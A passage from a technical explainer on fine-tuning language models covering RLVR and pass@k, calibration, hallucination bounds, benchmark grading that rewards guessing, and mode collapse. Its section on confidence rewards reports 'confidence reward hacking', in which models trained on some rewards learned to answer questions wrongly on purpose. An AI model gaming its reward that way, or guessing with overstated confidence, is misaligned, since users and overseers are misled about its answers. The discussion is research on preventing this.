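| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The first two columns show the same pattern that Yue and colleagues reported. The RL model does about as well with one attempt as the base model does with four, but its advantage is gone by 256 attempts. The advantage is still 8.6 points at 64 attempts, so anyone who stopped at pass@32, as Bansal and colleagues did, would have classed this training as expansion. The two camps may therefore disagree partly because they tested different values of $k$.

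The last column is harder to reconcile with either view. The hybrid solved 81 of the 120 problems, about seven more than the RL model, with a 95% interval for the difference of 0.8 to 11.0 percentage points. The interval for its lead over the base model includes zero, so that lead could be chance. Choosing one of the two models at random to write each whole response, with the RL model chosen 92% of the time, solved only 61.5% of the problems, so the benefit comes from combining the models within a response. A similar pair of models with 8 billion weights showed the same order, with 72.5% for the hybrid, 68.3% for the base model and 66.8% for the RL model.

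The RL model's own pass@256 thus seems to understate what it learned from reward training. Its choices are useful on problems it often fails to solve alone, perhaps because its responses have become too alike. It produced 3.2 different openings in 16 responses, compared with 9.7 for the hybrid and 15.6 for the base model. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish that this loss of variety causes the difference, or that reward training created solutions the base model lacked. The hybrid also runs two models for every token, so it doesn't reduce the computation needed to get the same answers.

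### What counts as an ability

A correct answer that appears once in 256 attempts may not be evidence of ability. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get 23% of the problems right at least once in 256 tries. If it could narrow each problem down to 100 equally likely answers, it would reach 92%. Zhang and colleagues' base model gave 9.4 different final answers per problem in 16 attempts, while the RL model gave 8.0. Some of the base model's late successes are probably lucky guesses, and a model with more varied answers gets more of them. Lucky guesses may also explain part of the hybrid's lead. Cai and colleagues mention studies that judge the reasoning as well as the answer, and their results are more favourable to RLVR.

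Output limits can distort the comparison too. On AIME, the RL model's responses averaged about 6,500 tokens and the base model's about 3,200. The limit was 8,192 tokens, so it probably cut off some of the RL model's responses that would have ended correctly. Limits or formatting may also have affected the curriculum experiment. Cai and colleagues' untrained Qwen3-8B model scored 20.3% on MATH500 at the first attempt, while Zhang and colleagues measured 76.0% for Qwen3-8B-Base. The setups differ, but with such a low starting score, some of the gains could have come from finishing answers or formatting them properly.

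The choice of base model matters as much. Developers now put worked reasoning into the later part of pretraining, so base models already have more of the abilities that reward fine-tuning might otherwise add. A base model may be able to solve a problem only because its developers trained it on similar solutions. All the models in these experiments had between 1 and 8 billion weights, and nearly all the tests were mathematical. The same balance may not hold for the largest models of late 2026, which companies train with far more computation and on many other kinds of task.

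For small open models and a few hundred attempts per problem, most of the gain from ordinary RLVR seems to come from raising the probability of correct responses the model could already give. RLVR does more than favour likely text, since power sampling does much worse on hard problems. There is weaker evidence that RLVR can enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, and the clearest case needed a teacher. Such new abilities are most plausible when training lasts longer or developers find a way to give the model its first successes.

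Whether that means the base model can solve the problems depends on how someone will use the model. With a reliable checker, 256 attempts may be practical, and pass@256 is the relevant measure. For a user who gets one answer and can't check it, the relevant measure is pass@1, which reward fine-tuning nearly doubled on AIME.

The distinction also becomes less clear on long tasks. Suppose a task has ten independent steps and the base model gets each one right with probability 0.1. It completes the whole task about once in ten billion attempts. If rewards on the separate steps raise each probability to 0.9, the model completes the task about 35% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but it would almost certainly not complete the task in a test with 256 attempts. It would also almost never earn a reward given only for the finished task, so training would have to start by rewarding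 the steps.

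## Confidence, guessing and false statements

A user who gets one answer and can't check it needs to know how likely that answer is to be right. People use three numbers as "the model's confidence", and the three can differ widely.

A language model's "confidence" can refer to three different things. The first is the probability of an exact string, such as 0.25 for "In 1931", which is lower when the same answer has several common wordings. The second is the probability of an answer summed over all its wordings, which testers estimate by sampling many responses and grouping them by meaning. The third is the confidence a model states when asked, such as "90% sure". The model generates this statement as it does any other text, and nothing in pretraining forces it to match the other two.

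None of these has to equal the chance that the answer is true. The 0.40 for "Unknown" on the bridge question is the share of texts that answer this way, not a 40% doubt about the year. Likewise, the 0.417 for 1931 after "In" is the share of texts giving a year that give 1931. We could read it as a 41.7% chance of being right only if answers with that probability were right 41.7% of the time over many such questions. This agreement, called calibration, is a property of a set of questions, so the bridge question alone can't show whether a model has it.

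### Why pretraining favours calibration

Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to its top answer on each of a set of questions, but that answer matches the text only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability to 60% and scaling up the alternatives would reduce the loss by about 0.023 nats per question. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss. The paper then assumes that pretraining finds such adjustments when they are easy to learn. This is plausible because it doesn't require the model to be close to optimal.

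The adjustment has to start with the first token. To make every wording of "Paris" less likely, a model needs some estimate, before it writes anything, of how likely it is to answer "Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expected base models to be calibrated when they answer directly, but not necessarily when they reason first, because a model can't predict its final answer when it starts reasoning.

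Researchers ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. For each question, they drew 50 responses at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with under a billion weights. When base models wrote out their reasoning, they became underconfident on mathematics. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a weak plurality of the 50 responses.

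The training loss compares a model's predictions only with the training text, so good calibration on trivia also depends on that text being mostly right. If a mistake is common in the text, a model that matches the text will be too confident in that mistake.

### What reward training does to confidence

In the best-known measurement of calibration, from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the pretrained model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right. The match was clearly worse after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala (2024) reprint the measurement in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

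Nakkiran and colleagues found the same tendency in newer models. Many fine-tuned versions were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the base model and the supervised fine-tuned version were better calibrated than the version then trained with DPO. This fits the theory, because supervised fine-tuning keeps the cross-entropy loss and DPO doesn't.

A reward for correctness pushes a model towards overconfidence. Suppose that, on each of many questions, a model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, and that these match how often each answer is right. If a correct answer earns one point, sampling from these probabilities earns an average of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points per question, while always giving the more likely answer earns 0.60. Training therefore raises the probability of the more likely answer, towards 100% if there is no KL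 penalty, but that answer is still right only 60% of the time.

A model's stated confidence may match its accuracy poorly even before reward training. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) asked the base model Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and to state its confidence. They measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence. The base model was right 39.7% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.53. After ordinary RLVR, accuracy rose to 63.0% and the error fell to 0.37.

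A model with 63% accuracy would have a calibration error of exactly 0.37 if it reported 100% confidence in every answer. After RLVR, the model's stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The drop in calibration error from 0.53 therefore seems to come from getting more answers right, without any improvement in telling which ones are right. On six other tests, RLVR left accuracy almost unchanged and raised the calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46.

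In sampling tests by Nakkiran and colleagues, base models from the same Qwen2.5 family were well calibrated, at least when they answered directly. A model's distribution can thus contain useful information about its uncertainty that is missing from its stated confidence.

### Why a calibrated model makes false statements

Researchers call a plausible but false statement a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala prove that a calibrated base model must sometimes hallucinate, even if everything in its training data is true. Their argument concerns facts that nobody can work out from other facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday.

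Suppose the training data contain a million such statements and 200,000 of them appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a classic statistical result, uses the share of a sample that appears once to estimate how much of any fresh text will be new. Here, about 20% of the lunch statements in fresh text would be absent from the training data. A model that only repeated statements from its training data would give those 20% no probability, so it would be badly calibrated and have an infinite loss on fresh text. A calibrated model has to put roughly 20% of its probability on statements that aren't in the training data. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so nearly all of the 20% goes to false statements.

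With 99% probability over the choice of facts and training data, the bound is

$$\text{rate of false statements}\ \ge\ \frac{n_1}{n}-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300\,F}{H}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n},$$

where $n$ is the number of training statements, $n_1$ the number of facts that appear once, $F$ the number of true facts and $H$ the number of plausible falsehoods. If there are 10,000 falsehoods for each fact and the model is perfectly calibrated, the example gives 0.20 − 0.03 − 0.007, or about 16%.

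The proof assumes that each document contains at most one such statement, that the training statements are all true, and that falsehoods greatly outnumber facts. It also assumes that, given the training data, no unseen statement is much more likely than the others. This last assumption would fail for people who eat the same lunch every day, and a model could learn such habits and make fewer errors.

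The result therefore covers less than the paper's title suggests. It gives no statistical reason for errors in arithmetic or about facts that appear many times. Kalai and Vempala point out that published articles usually appear many times in the training data, so chatbots' invented references need another explanation. The bound doesn't explain the wrong answer to the bridge question either. Many texts mention the opening year and most get it wrong, so a model that says "In 1931" is copying a common error.

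### From generating answers to classifying them

Kalai and Vempala's first proof left out prompts and the option of saying "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, add both by comparing generation with a yes-or-no problem. Half of the items in this problem are valid responses drawn from the training distribution, and half are random errors. A language model becomes a classifier if we accept every response to which it gives a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. For a single prompt with $|V|$ valid responses, they prove that

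$$\text{error rate}\ \ge\ 2\times\text{misclassification rate}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the probability that the model gives to the accepted responses and the probability that the text gives them.

If the training data never mention a person's birthday, a model might give each of 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the classifier's threshold is 1/364, and it rejects every date, including the right one. It is therefore wrong on the half of the items that contain the correct date. Because the classifier accepts nothing, $\delta$ is zero, and the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate, 364/365, is almost the same.

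A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors. The bound allows this because the training texts often give a date where the model never does, which makes $\delta$ large. Cross-entropy training tends to make $\delta$ small, because it tends to rescale the probabilities of the accepted responses when that would lower the loss. For the same reason, adding "I don't know" to the training text isn't enough to prevent errors. The model learns to say it about as often as the writers did, but the model and the writers may not be ignorant of the same things.

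For arbitrary facts, the bound is again close to the share of facts that appear once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model can get other facts wrong because it is a poor fit for the task. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it output 2 or 3 each time. The model's input is split into tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled out the word and counted one D.

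The proof applies to any model fitted to a distribution of text, regardless of the order in which it produces words, so writing one word at a time does not by itself explain such errors. The proof also does not show that a finished product must make errors. A program that used a table of known answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never make a false statement, but it would predict text very poorly.

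Kalai and colleagues say that models which don't make false statements should be poorly calibrated. They use "calibrated" to mean that a model's text matches the training text, so this isn't an argument for overconfidence. A model that declines whenever it is unsure is poorly calibrated in this sense, even though its confidence in the answers it does give may match their accuracy very well. Abstaining can't explain the drop in GPT-4's calibration, because the questions used to measure it had no option to abstain.

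### Grading that makes guessing pay

Fine-tuning could teach a model to abstain, but false statements survive it, which Kalai and colleagues blame on grading. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so any answer with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds the qualification that even a blind guess raises the expected score on multiple-choice tests, but on open questions the model needs some information about the answer.

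On the bridge question, suppose the model treats 0.417 as the chance that 1931 is right. Under right-or-wrong grading, answering "In 1931" has an expected score of 0.417 and "Unknown" scores 0. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the expected score for answering is 0.417 − 0.583, or −0.17, so abstaining is better. In general, if a wrong answer loses $L$ points, answering beats abstaining only when the chance of being right is above $L/(1+L)$.

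| Penalty for an error | Answering pays above | Expected score for "In 1931" | Score for "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.42 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.17 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.33 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −4.83 | 0 |

The penalty discourages this guess only because the model's confidence in it is low. If 95% of the writers who gave a year had written 1931, a model whose confidence matched that share would give this wrong answer at every penalty in the table.

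Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave only partial credit. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but its accuracy was slightly lower, so ranking by accuracy places it below o4-mini.

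One simple safeguard is to have a model answer twice and then judge whether its two answers agree, with the system abstaining if they don't. In tests on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, this reduced both errors and accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

The evidence that grading makes false statements persist is still indirect. These comparisons show that common tests favour guessing, but they don't measure how much of a released model's guessing comes from developers' attention to those tests. Developers can also penalise errors in their own rewards, even if public leaderboards don't. Kalai and colleagues respond that accuracy scores guide choices throughout development, including which data and algorithms to use. The link is more direct in RLVR, where the reward is often a right-or-wrong grade, which makes models less likely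 to answer "Unknown".

Human ratings may have the same effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a theoretical overview, points out that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models inherit this preference. Changing the benchmarks would not remove this preference.

Search supplies many missing facts, but when it finds nothing, right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess. OpenAI says in *Why language models hallucinate*, its summary for general readers, that accuracy can never reach 100% because some real questions can't be answered.

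Kalai and colleagues propose that existing benchmarks should state the penalty for wrong answers in each question, which they call an open rubric. If the penalty were hidden, a model would be at a disadvantage just for assuming a different one. When the prompt states it, the same model can guess if errors carry no penalty and abstain if they carry a large one. They report that GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini in accuracy under open rubrics. They acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories that leave out hedging, partly correct answers and requests for clarification.

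### Matching the remedy to the cause

Telling a model to abstain more often does little to prevent errors it makes with high confidence, and a better reward doesn't fix errors caused by chance during sampling. The table groups the common causes of error by the stage at which they arise.

| Stage | Cause of the false statement | Example | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and loss | The fact is rare or absent | An obscure person's birthday | Search or a database; otherwise abstaining |
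| Data and loss | Many texts repeat the same error | 1931 for the bridge | Better sources, reweighting or corrected examples |
| Data and loss | The model can't compute the answer directly | Counting letters | Written reasoning or a tool |
| Decoding | A random draw picks an unlikely answer | A model that gives the right capital 95% of the time names another city | Lower temperature or a vote over several samples |
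| Decoding | A token-by-token rule prefers a guess | Greedy decoding returns "In 1931" over "Unknown" | Comparing whole responses, grouped by meaning |
| Reward | Guessing scores at least as well as abstaining | A checker gives "Unknown" the same 0 as a wrong year | Penalties for errors or credit for abstaining |
| Reward | Raters prefer a confident tone | An answer with an invented source | Checking facts before rating |

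The remedies can conflict. Voting over samples corrects the occasional wrong capital, but on the bridge question it would make the model answer 1931 more consistently. A prompt can also change how often a model abstains without changing its weights, and *I-CALM* (2026) uses this approach to encourage abstention. The approach is most likely to help where the model has some usable signal of its own uncertainty.

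### Rewards for honest confidence

Instead of making the model choose between answering and abstaining, a developer can reward it for stating how sure it is. Damani and colleagues use a reward that subtracts the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence $c$ and the outcome:

$$R = a-(c-a)^2,\qquad a=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the answer is right}\\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

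If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest at $c=p$, where it equals $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model maximizes its expected reward by giving its most probable answer and reporting its true confidence. If the model has a 41.7% chance of being right about 1931, reporting that probability gives an expected reward of 0.17. Reporting full confidence gives −0.17, the same as answering under a penalty of 1, and reporting zero confidence gives 0, the same as abstaining.

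Some ways of scoring confidence favor deliberately wrong answers. Suppose the reward subtracts a logarithmic penalty instead, so that a right answer earns $1+\log c$ and a wrong one earns $\log(1-c)$. Answering 1931 with honest confidence now earns −0.26 on average, while a deliberately absurd answer with almost no confidence earns about 0. A model with less than about a 65% chance of being right would score higher by answering wrongly on purpose. Doubling the weight of the Brier score creates a similar incentive below 50%.

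Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and work out which rewards avoid it. These safe rewards can be built from penalties for guessing. One answer is graded at every threshold $t$ from 0 to 1, with a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for an error, and the model counts as abstaining whenever its stated confidence $c$ is below $t$. Averaging these grades with weights $2(1-t)$ gives $2c-c^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one, which is the Brier reward above. Tan and colleagues prove that every safe reward is a weighted sum of this kind, plus fixed amounts for right and wrong answers, where the amount for right answers is at least as large. In their experiments, some models trained on unsafe rewards learned to answer selected questions wrongly, whereas the safe rewards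 were resistant to this.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the Brier reward on a version of HotpotQA in which they had removed some of the paragraphs needed for an answer, so that some questions were much harder than others. The table compares it with RLVR on the original HotpotQA and on six tests from other areas:

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
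|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR plus a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness plus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier reward almost eliminated the calibration error on the training task with little loss of accuracy. The error on unfamiliar tasks was 0.21, which is still large but less than half the error after RLVR. The separate classifier did almost as well, but it requires training and running a second large model. In a parallel experiment on mathematics, the Brier reward reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10. A short round of supervised fine-tuning beforehand improved calibration further, but accuracy on other subjects fell sharply. These results come from one model of modest size, and larger models may state their confidence more accurately to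 begin with. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the same reward to confidence that the model expresses during its reasoning.

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) objects that such training calibrates the confidence a model reports rather than its underlying uncertainty. The reported number depends on the wording of the answer and the format of the prompt, and a model could learn to report "60%" while giving the same answer in every sample. The paper instead proposes rewarding calibration in the distribution of meanings across sampled answers. Results from Damani and colleagues partly answer the objection, because their training also made the stated confidence more consistent. It varied less when the model reached the same answer by different reasoning, and the model less often expressed high confidence in contradictory answers.

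## Why fine-tuned models give less varied answers

When a request has many equally good responses, such as "tell me a joke" or "pick a random number", fine-tuned models vary their responses much less than base models do. Researchers call this mode collapse, after the term "mode" for a peak of a distribution. Giving the same answer every time is fine when a question has one right answer, but it is a drawback for requests like these.

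### How much variety disappears

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the base model Llama 3.1 with four fine-tuned versions of it. They asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers. The base model's answers were spread fairly evenly, with a slight excess of 7s. The fine-tuned versions' answers were roughly ten or more times further from an even spread, and Meta's own chat version gave 7 most of the time. When asked for ten numbers in a row, the fine-tuned versions spread their choices better but usually didn't repeat any number. Only about one in 650 truly random sequences of this kind has no repeats.

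This predictability is a disadvantage in games. In rock-paper-scissors against a program that had access to each model's move probabilities, the 70-billion-weight base model won 34% of rounds and lost 49%, while Meta's chat version won 17% and lost 67%. In a small contest, human judges found the base models' poems more original, though the fine-tuned models' poems tended to be more pleasant.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much variety the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 models lost at each training stage. They sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, from summaries to stories, and compared how much the responses differed in meaning. The table gives the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

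| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | RLVR | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (RLVR straight from the base model) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The wording can hide this loss. On story prompts, the Think model's vocabulary became more varied while its stories became more alike in meaning.

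Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers, so losing it is an improvement. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct responses, 83% of the drop in variety remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of programming problems. The Think and Instruct models' stories also beat the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety on stories but won only about half of its comparisons.

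### Ruling out the decoding procedure

Repeated answers in a chat app may come from the app's settings, since even a base model would tell the same joke nearly every time at a low enough temperature.

The measurements above don't have this problem. West and Potts ran their games at temperature 1 without truncation, and they report that the bias in single numbers persists after adjusting for temperature. Karouzos and colleagues used temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 for every model, which probably understates the loss of variety, since the recommended temperature for the base model is 1. When they made the Think models answer without reasoning first, accuracy fell on hard tasks but variety hardly changed, so the written reasoning didn't cause the similarity between answers.

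### What the ideal solution predicts

With a KL penalty, the optimum of reward fine-tuning is the tilted distribution. For two responses $a$ and $b$ it gives

$$\frac{q^*(a\mid x)}{q^*(b\mid x)}=\frac{q_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}{q_{\text{ref}}(b\mid x)}\;e^{(r_a-r_b)/\beta}.$$

Suppose a reference model gives two jokes equal probability, and their rewards are 0.8 and 0.7. At $\beta=0.05$, dividing the reward difference by $\beta$ gives an exponent of 2, so the odds become 7.39 to 1 and the first joke's probability rises to 88%. At $\beta=0.01$, it rises to 99.995%. A weak KL penalty can therefore make a model choose one joke almost every time, even if most readers wouldn't notice a difference between the two.

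If the two jokes earn equal rewards, they keep their reference probabilities, whether 50% each or 90% and 10%, however weak the penalty is. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) count both this effect and the previous one as faults of the objective. But here the objective only preserves an existing imbalance. When a checker gives every right answer the same score, any further collapse among right answers must come from the training process.

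The RLVR stage of Olmo's Think and Instruct models had no KL penalty, yet it changed average variety by at most 5 points, so a missing penalty doesn't seem to always cause collapse. The effect differed greatly between tasks, however. On grade-school mathematics, this stage removed 37% of the base model's variety from the Instruct model.

### Familiar text and narrow examples

Human raters may prefer one of two equally good answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute this to typicality bias, a tendency to favour familiar text. In 6,874 pairs of responses with equal ratings for correctness, they found that the response to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to be rated more helpful.

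If the reward includes $\alpha$ times the reference model's log-probability, the optimum over equally good responses is again a power distribution, with exponent $1+\alpha/\beta$. For example, with $\alpha=0.2$, two equally good jokes that start at 60% and 40% move to 69% and 31% when $\beta=0.2$ (exponent 2), and to 88% and 12% when $\beta=0.05$ (exponent 5). Under this bias, a weaker penalty reduces variety even when the jokes are equally good.

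Zhang, Yu and colleagues give an example in which Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all told the same joke about coffee. Raters' taste for familiar text could explain this. But familiar text may also be easier to follow, so part of the preference they measured could reflect real quality. Raters' tastes also can't explain a loss of variety that occurs during supervised fine-tuning.

The cross-entropy loss used in supervised fine-tuning trains a model to match the variety of its examples, so a model trained on narrow examples gives less varied answers. The Think model's examples came from only two teacher models. The Instruct model started from the Think model's supervised version and then trained on examples from more sources, which restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. This suggests that the examples, rather than the loss function, reduced the variety, although retraining a model that has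 already lost variety isn't a clean comparison. DPO removed much more variety from the Instruct model than from the Think model, which had less left to lose. Because an algorithm's effect depends on the data and on what earlier stages have already removed, it isn't safe to blame one algorithm in general.

### Does maximising expected reward cause collapse?

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that collapse follows from maximising expected reward itself. They consider a model that chooses among a few outcomes through softmax and follows the exact gradient. If $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $A_i$ is its advantage (its reward minus the current average), then

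$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_iA_i-p_jA_j.$$

Training multiplies each outcome's advantage by its current probability. If two outcomes are equally good, the more common one gets the larger increase, and the gap between them grows.

Suppose a model answers the bridge question with "In 1932" 30% of the time, "It opened in 1932" 20% of the time and "Unknown" otherwise. Both right answers earn 1 and "Unknown" earns 0. The equation then gives:

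| Total share of right answers | "In 1932" | "It opened in 1932" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 30% | 20% |
| 90% | 62% | 28% |
| 99% | 82% | 17% |
| 99.9% | 93% | 7% |

The odds of one answer over the other grow from 1.5 to nearly 13, even though both receive the same reward. RLVR without a KL penalty could plausibly reduce variety in this way.

Sinha, Elango and Liu go too far in calling collapse unavoidable. By their own equation, the ratio between the probabilities of equally good answers stops changing when every outcome earns the same reward, because all the advantages are then zero. Expected reward isn't the only cause either, since an update that changed each log-probability by its advantage alone would also raise expected reward but leave that ratio unchanged. A KL penalty also changes the optimum. In a small test with two equally rewarded regions, Nicolicioiu and colleagues found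 that GRPO kept both at every penalty above zero.

The proposed correction, inverse probability scaling, divides each response's reward by the share of its group that reached the same outcome. If 12 of 16 responses give one right answer and 4 give another, their rewards become 1.33 and 4. In theory, training then makes each outcome's probability proportional to its reward, so the jokes with rewards of 0.8 and 0.7 would get 53% and 47%.

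Sinha, Elango and Liu tested this on three reasoning tasks where many hypotheses fit the evidence and the full list is known. Models trained with ordinary GRPO found 16%, 32% and 10% of the acceptable hypotheses, compared with 44%, 90% and 61% for models trained with the correction. The results depended on the settings, though. On the first task, models trained with the correction found only 18% when groups had four responses.

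Making each answer's probability proportional to its reward can favor mediocre answers when scores are graded. If one excellent answer earns 1 and a hundred mediocre ones earn 0.1 each, the mediocre answers together get 91% of the probability. The method also needs a rule for deciding which responses count as the same outcome, which is much harder for stories than for a list of hypotheses.

### Is the direction of the KL divergence to blame?

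The usual penalty is the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_{\text{ref}})$, which is averaged over the fine-tuned model's responses. The forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,q)$, is averaged over the reference model's. Textbooks call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mode-covering". When fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks, minimizing reverse KL tends to place the curve on one peak, while minimizing forward KL stretches it over both.

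Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, conclude that the reverse penalty is a primary cause of lost variety. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the bell-curve intuition does not carry over to reward fine-tuning, where the penalty also helps determine the target. With a forward penalty, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

$$q^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\beta\,q_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\lambda-r(x,y)},$$

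where $\lambda$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the two equally likely jokes with rewards of 0.8 and 0.7, the lower-scoring joke ends up with these shares:

| $\beta$ | Reverse penalty | Forward penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 0.05 | 11.9% | 19.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 4.8% |
| 0.001 | practically 0 | 0.5% |

The forward penalty also concentrates the distribution as $\beta$ falls, though more gently. With equal rewards, both penalties preserve the reference model's probability ratio. This supports GX-Chen and colleagues' view that variety depends mainly on the reward gaps, the strength of the penalty and the reference probabilities. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the reverse-penalty optimum to prove that collapse can't happen, since every response keeps some probability. That is formally true, but at $\beta=0.001$ the second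 joke's probability is about $4\times10^{-44}$, too small for it to appear in practice.

Experiments haven't settled the dispute. Li, Zhou and colleagues report that their forward-KL method beats GRPO on pass@1 and on pass@k, which often falls during ordinary RLVR. But they applied the penalty only to problems that the starting model already solved reliably, using saved correct responses, and dropped it for harder ones. The gain could equally come from practising old solutions rather than from the direction of the divergence. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better for mathematics in a model with 1.7 billion weights, probably because forward KL kept the output more random than was useful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* even credits reverse KL with preserving a model's earlier knowledge, because it can move one peak of the model's distribution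 towards the target without disturbing another.

### What the remedies recover and what they cost

Raising the temperature restores variety only while the alternatives still have a reasonable probability. Suppose fine-tuning has moved two possible next tokens from 60% and 40% to 99% and 1%. A temperature of 2 brings them to 91% and 9%. Restoring the original split takes a temperature of about 11. At that temperature, a token that was a million times less likely than the best one is drawn about 30% as often as the best one. With tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary, the result would be gibberish.

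Asking for several answers in one prompt works better, because the earlier answers are in the model's context and it can avoid repeating them. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking for five responses together with their probabilities. In creative writing, this produced responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those produced one at a time, and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. The simplest version lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models. Versions that added reasoning or several turns improved quality in the larger models.

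Asking for probabilities may not add much variety. On jokes, the variety score was 30.0 when the model was asked for one at a time, 58.8 when it was asked for five at once, and 62.5 when it was also asked for probabilities. On poems, the scores were 11.4, 18.3 and 21.9, so the probabilities added about as many points, which was a larger proportional gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse. Answers listed in one response aren't independent draws, as the missing repeats in West and Potts's number sequences show, so a list is useful for brainstorming but unreliable for simulating how often people would give each answer.

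Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at inference time alone can't repair the collapse. Their experiment supports this for one such change, switching off a model's reasoning, but they didn't test prompts that ask for several answers. Such prompts do produce more varied answers, which suggests that much of the variety remains in the model, even though repeated sampling from an ordinary prompt doesn't bring it out.

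Changing the objective requires another training run but can make ordinary samples more varied. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good responses that the reference model rarely gives. If two equally good answers start with probabilities of 90% and 10%, adding 0.11 to the rarer answer's reward at $\beta=0.05$ would bring both to 50%. They report that the method increased variety without reducing quality in language models and models that design molecules. But it would also promote rare, bad responses that mistakenly get high scores, so it needs a more reliable scorer than ordinary training does.

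More variety during training can also improve quality. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a loss that spreads probability over the sampled responses according to their rewards. On hard optimisation puzzles such as route planning, the average quality score rose from 40.1% with GRPO to 43.9%, presumably because the model kept exploring after it found its first workable solution. The paper describes the method as approximating forward KL, but its loss is a squared error, so the gain doesn't show which direction of KL is better.

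## Is a fine-tuned model still a predictor, and does it seek reward?

Fine-tuned models often give a narrower range of answers than appears in the text they learned from, so their probabilities evidently no longer match that text. Some people say that a chat model is still just a next-token predictor, whatever training came later, while others say that the rewards have turned it into something that pursues reward. Both groups infer how a model works from how its developers trained it.

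### The case for "just a next-token predictor"

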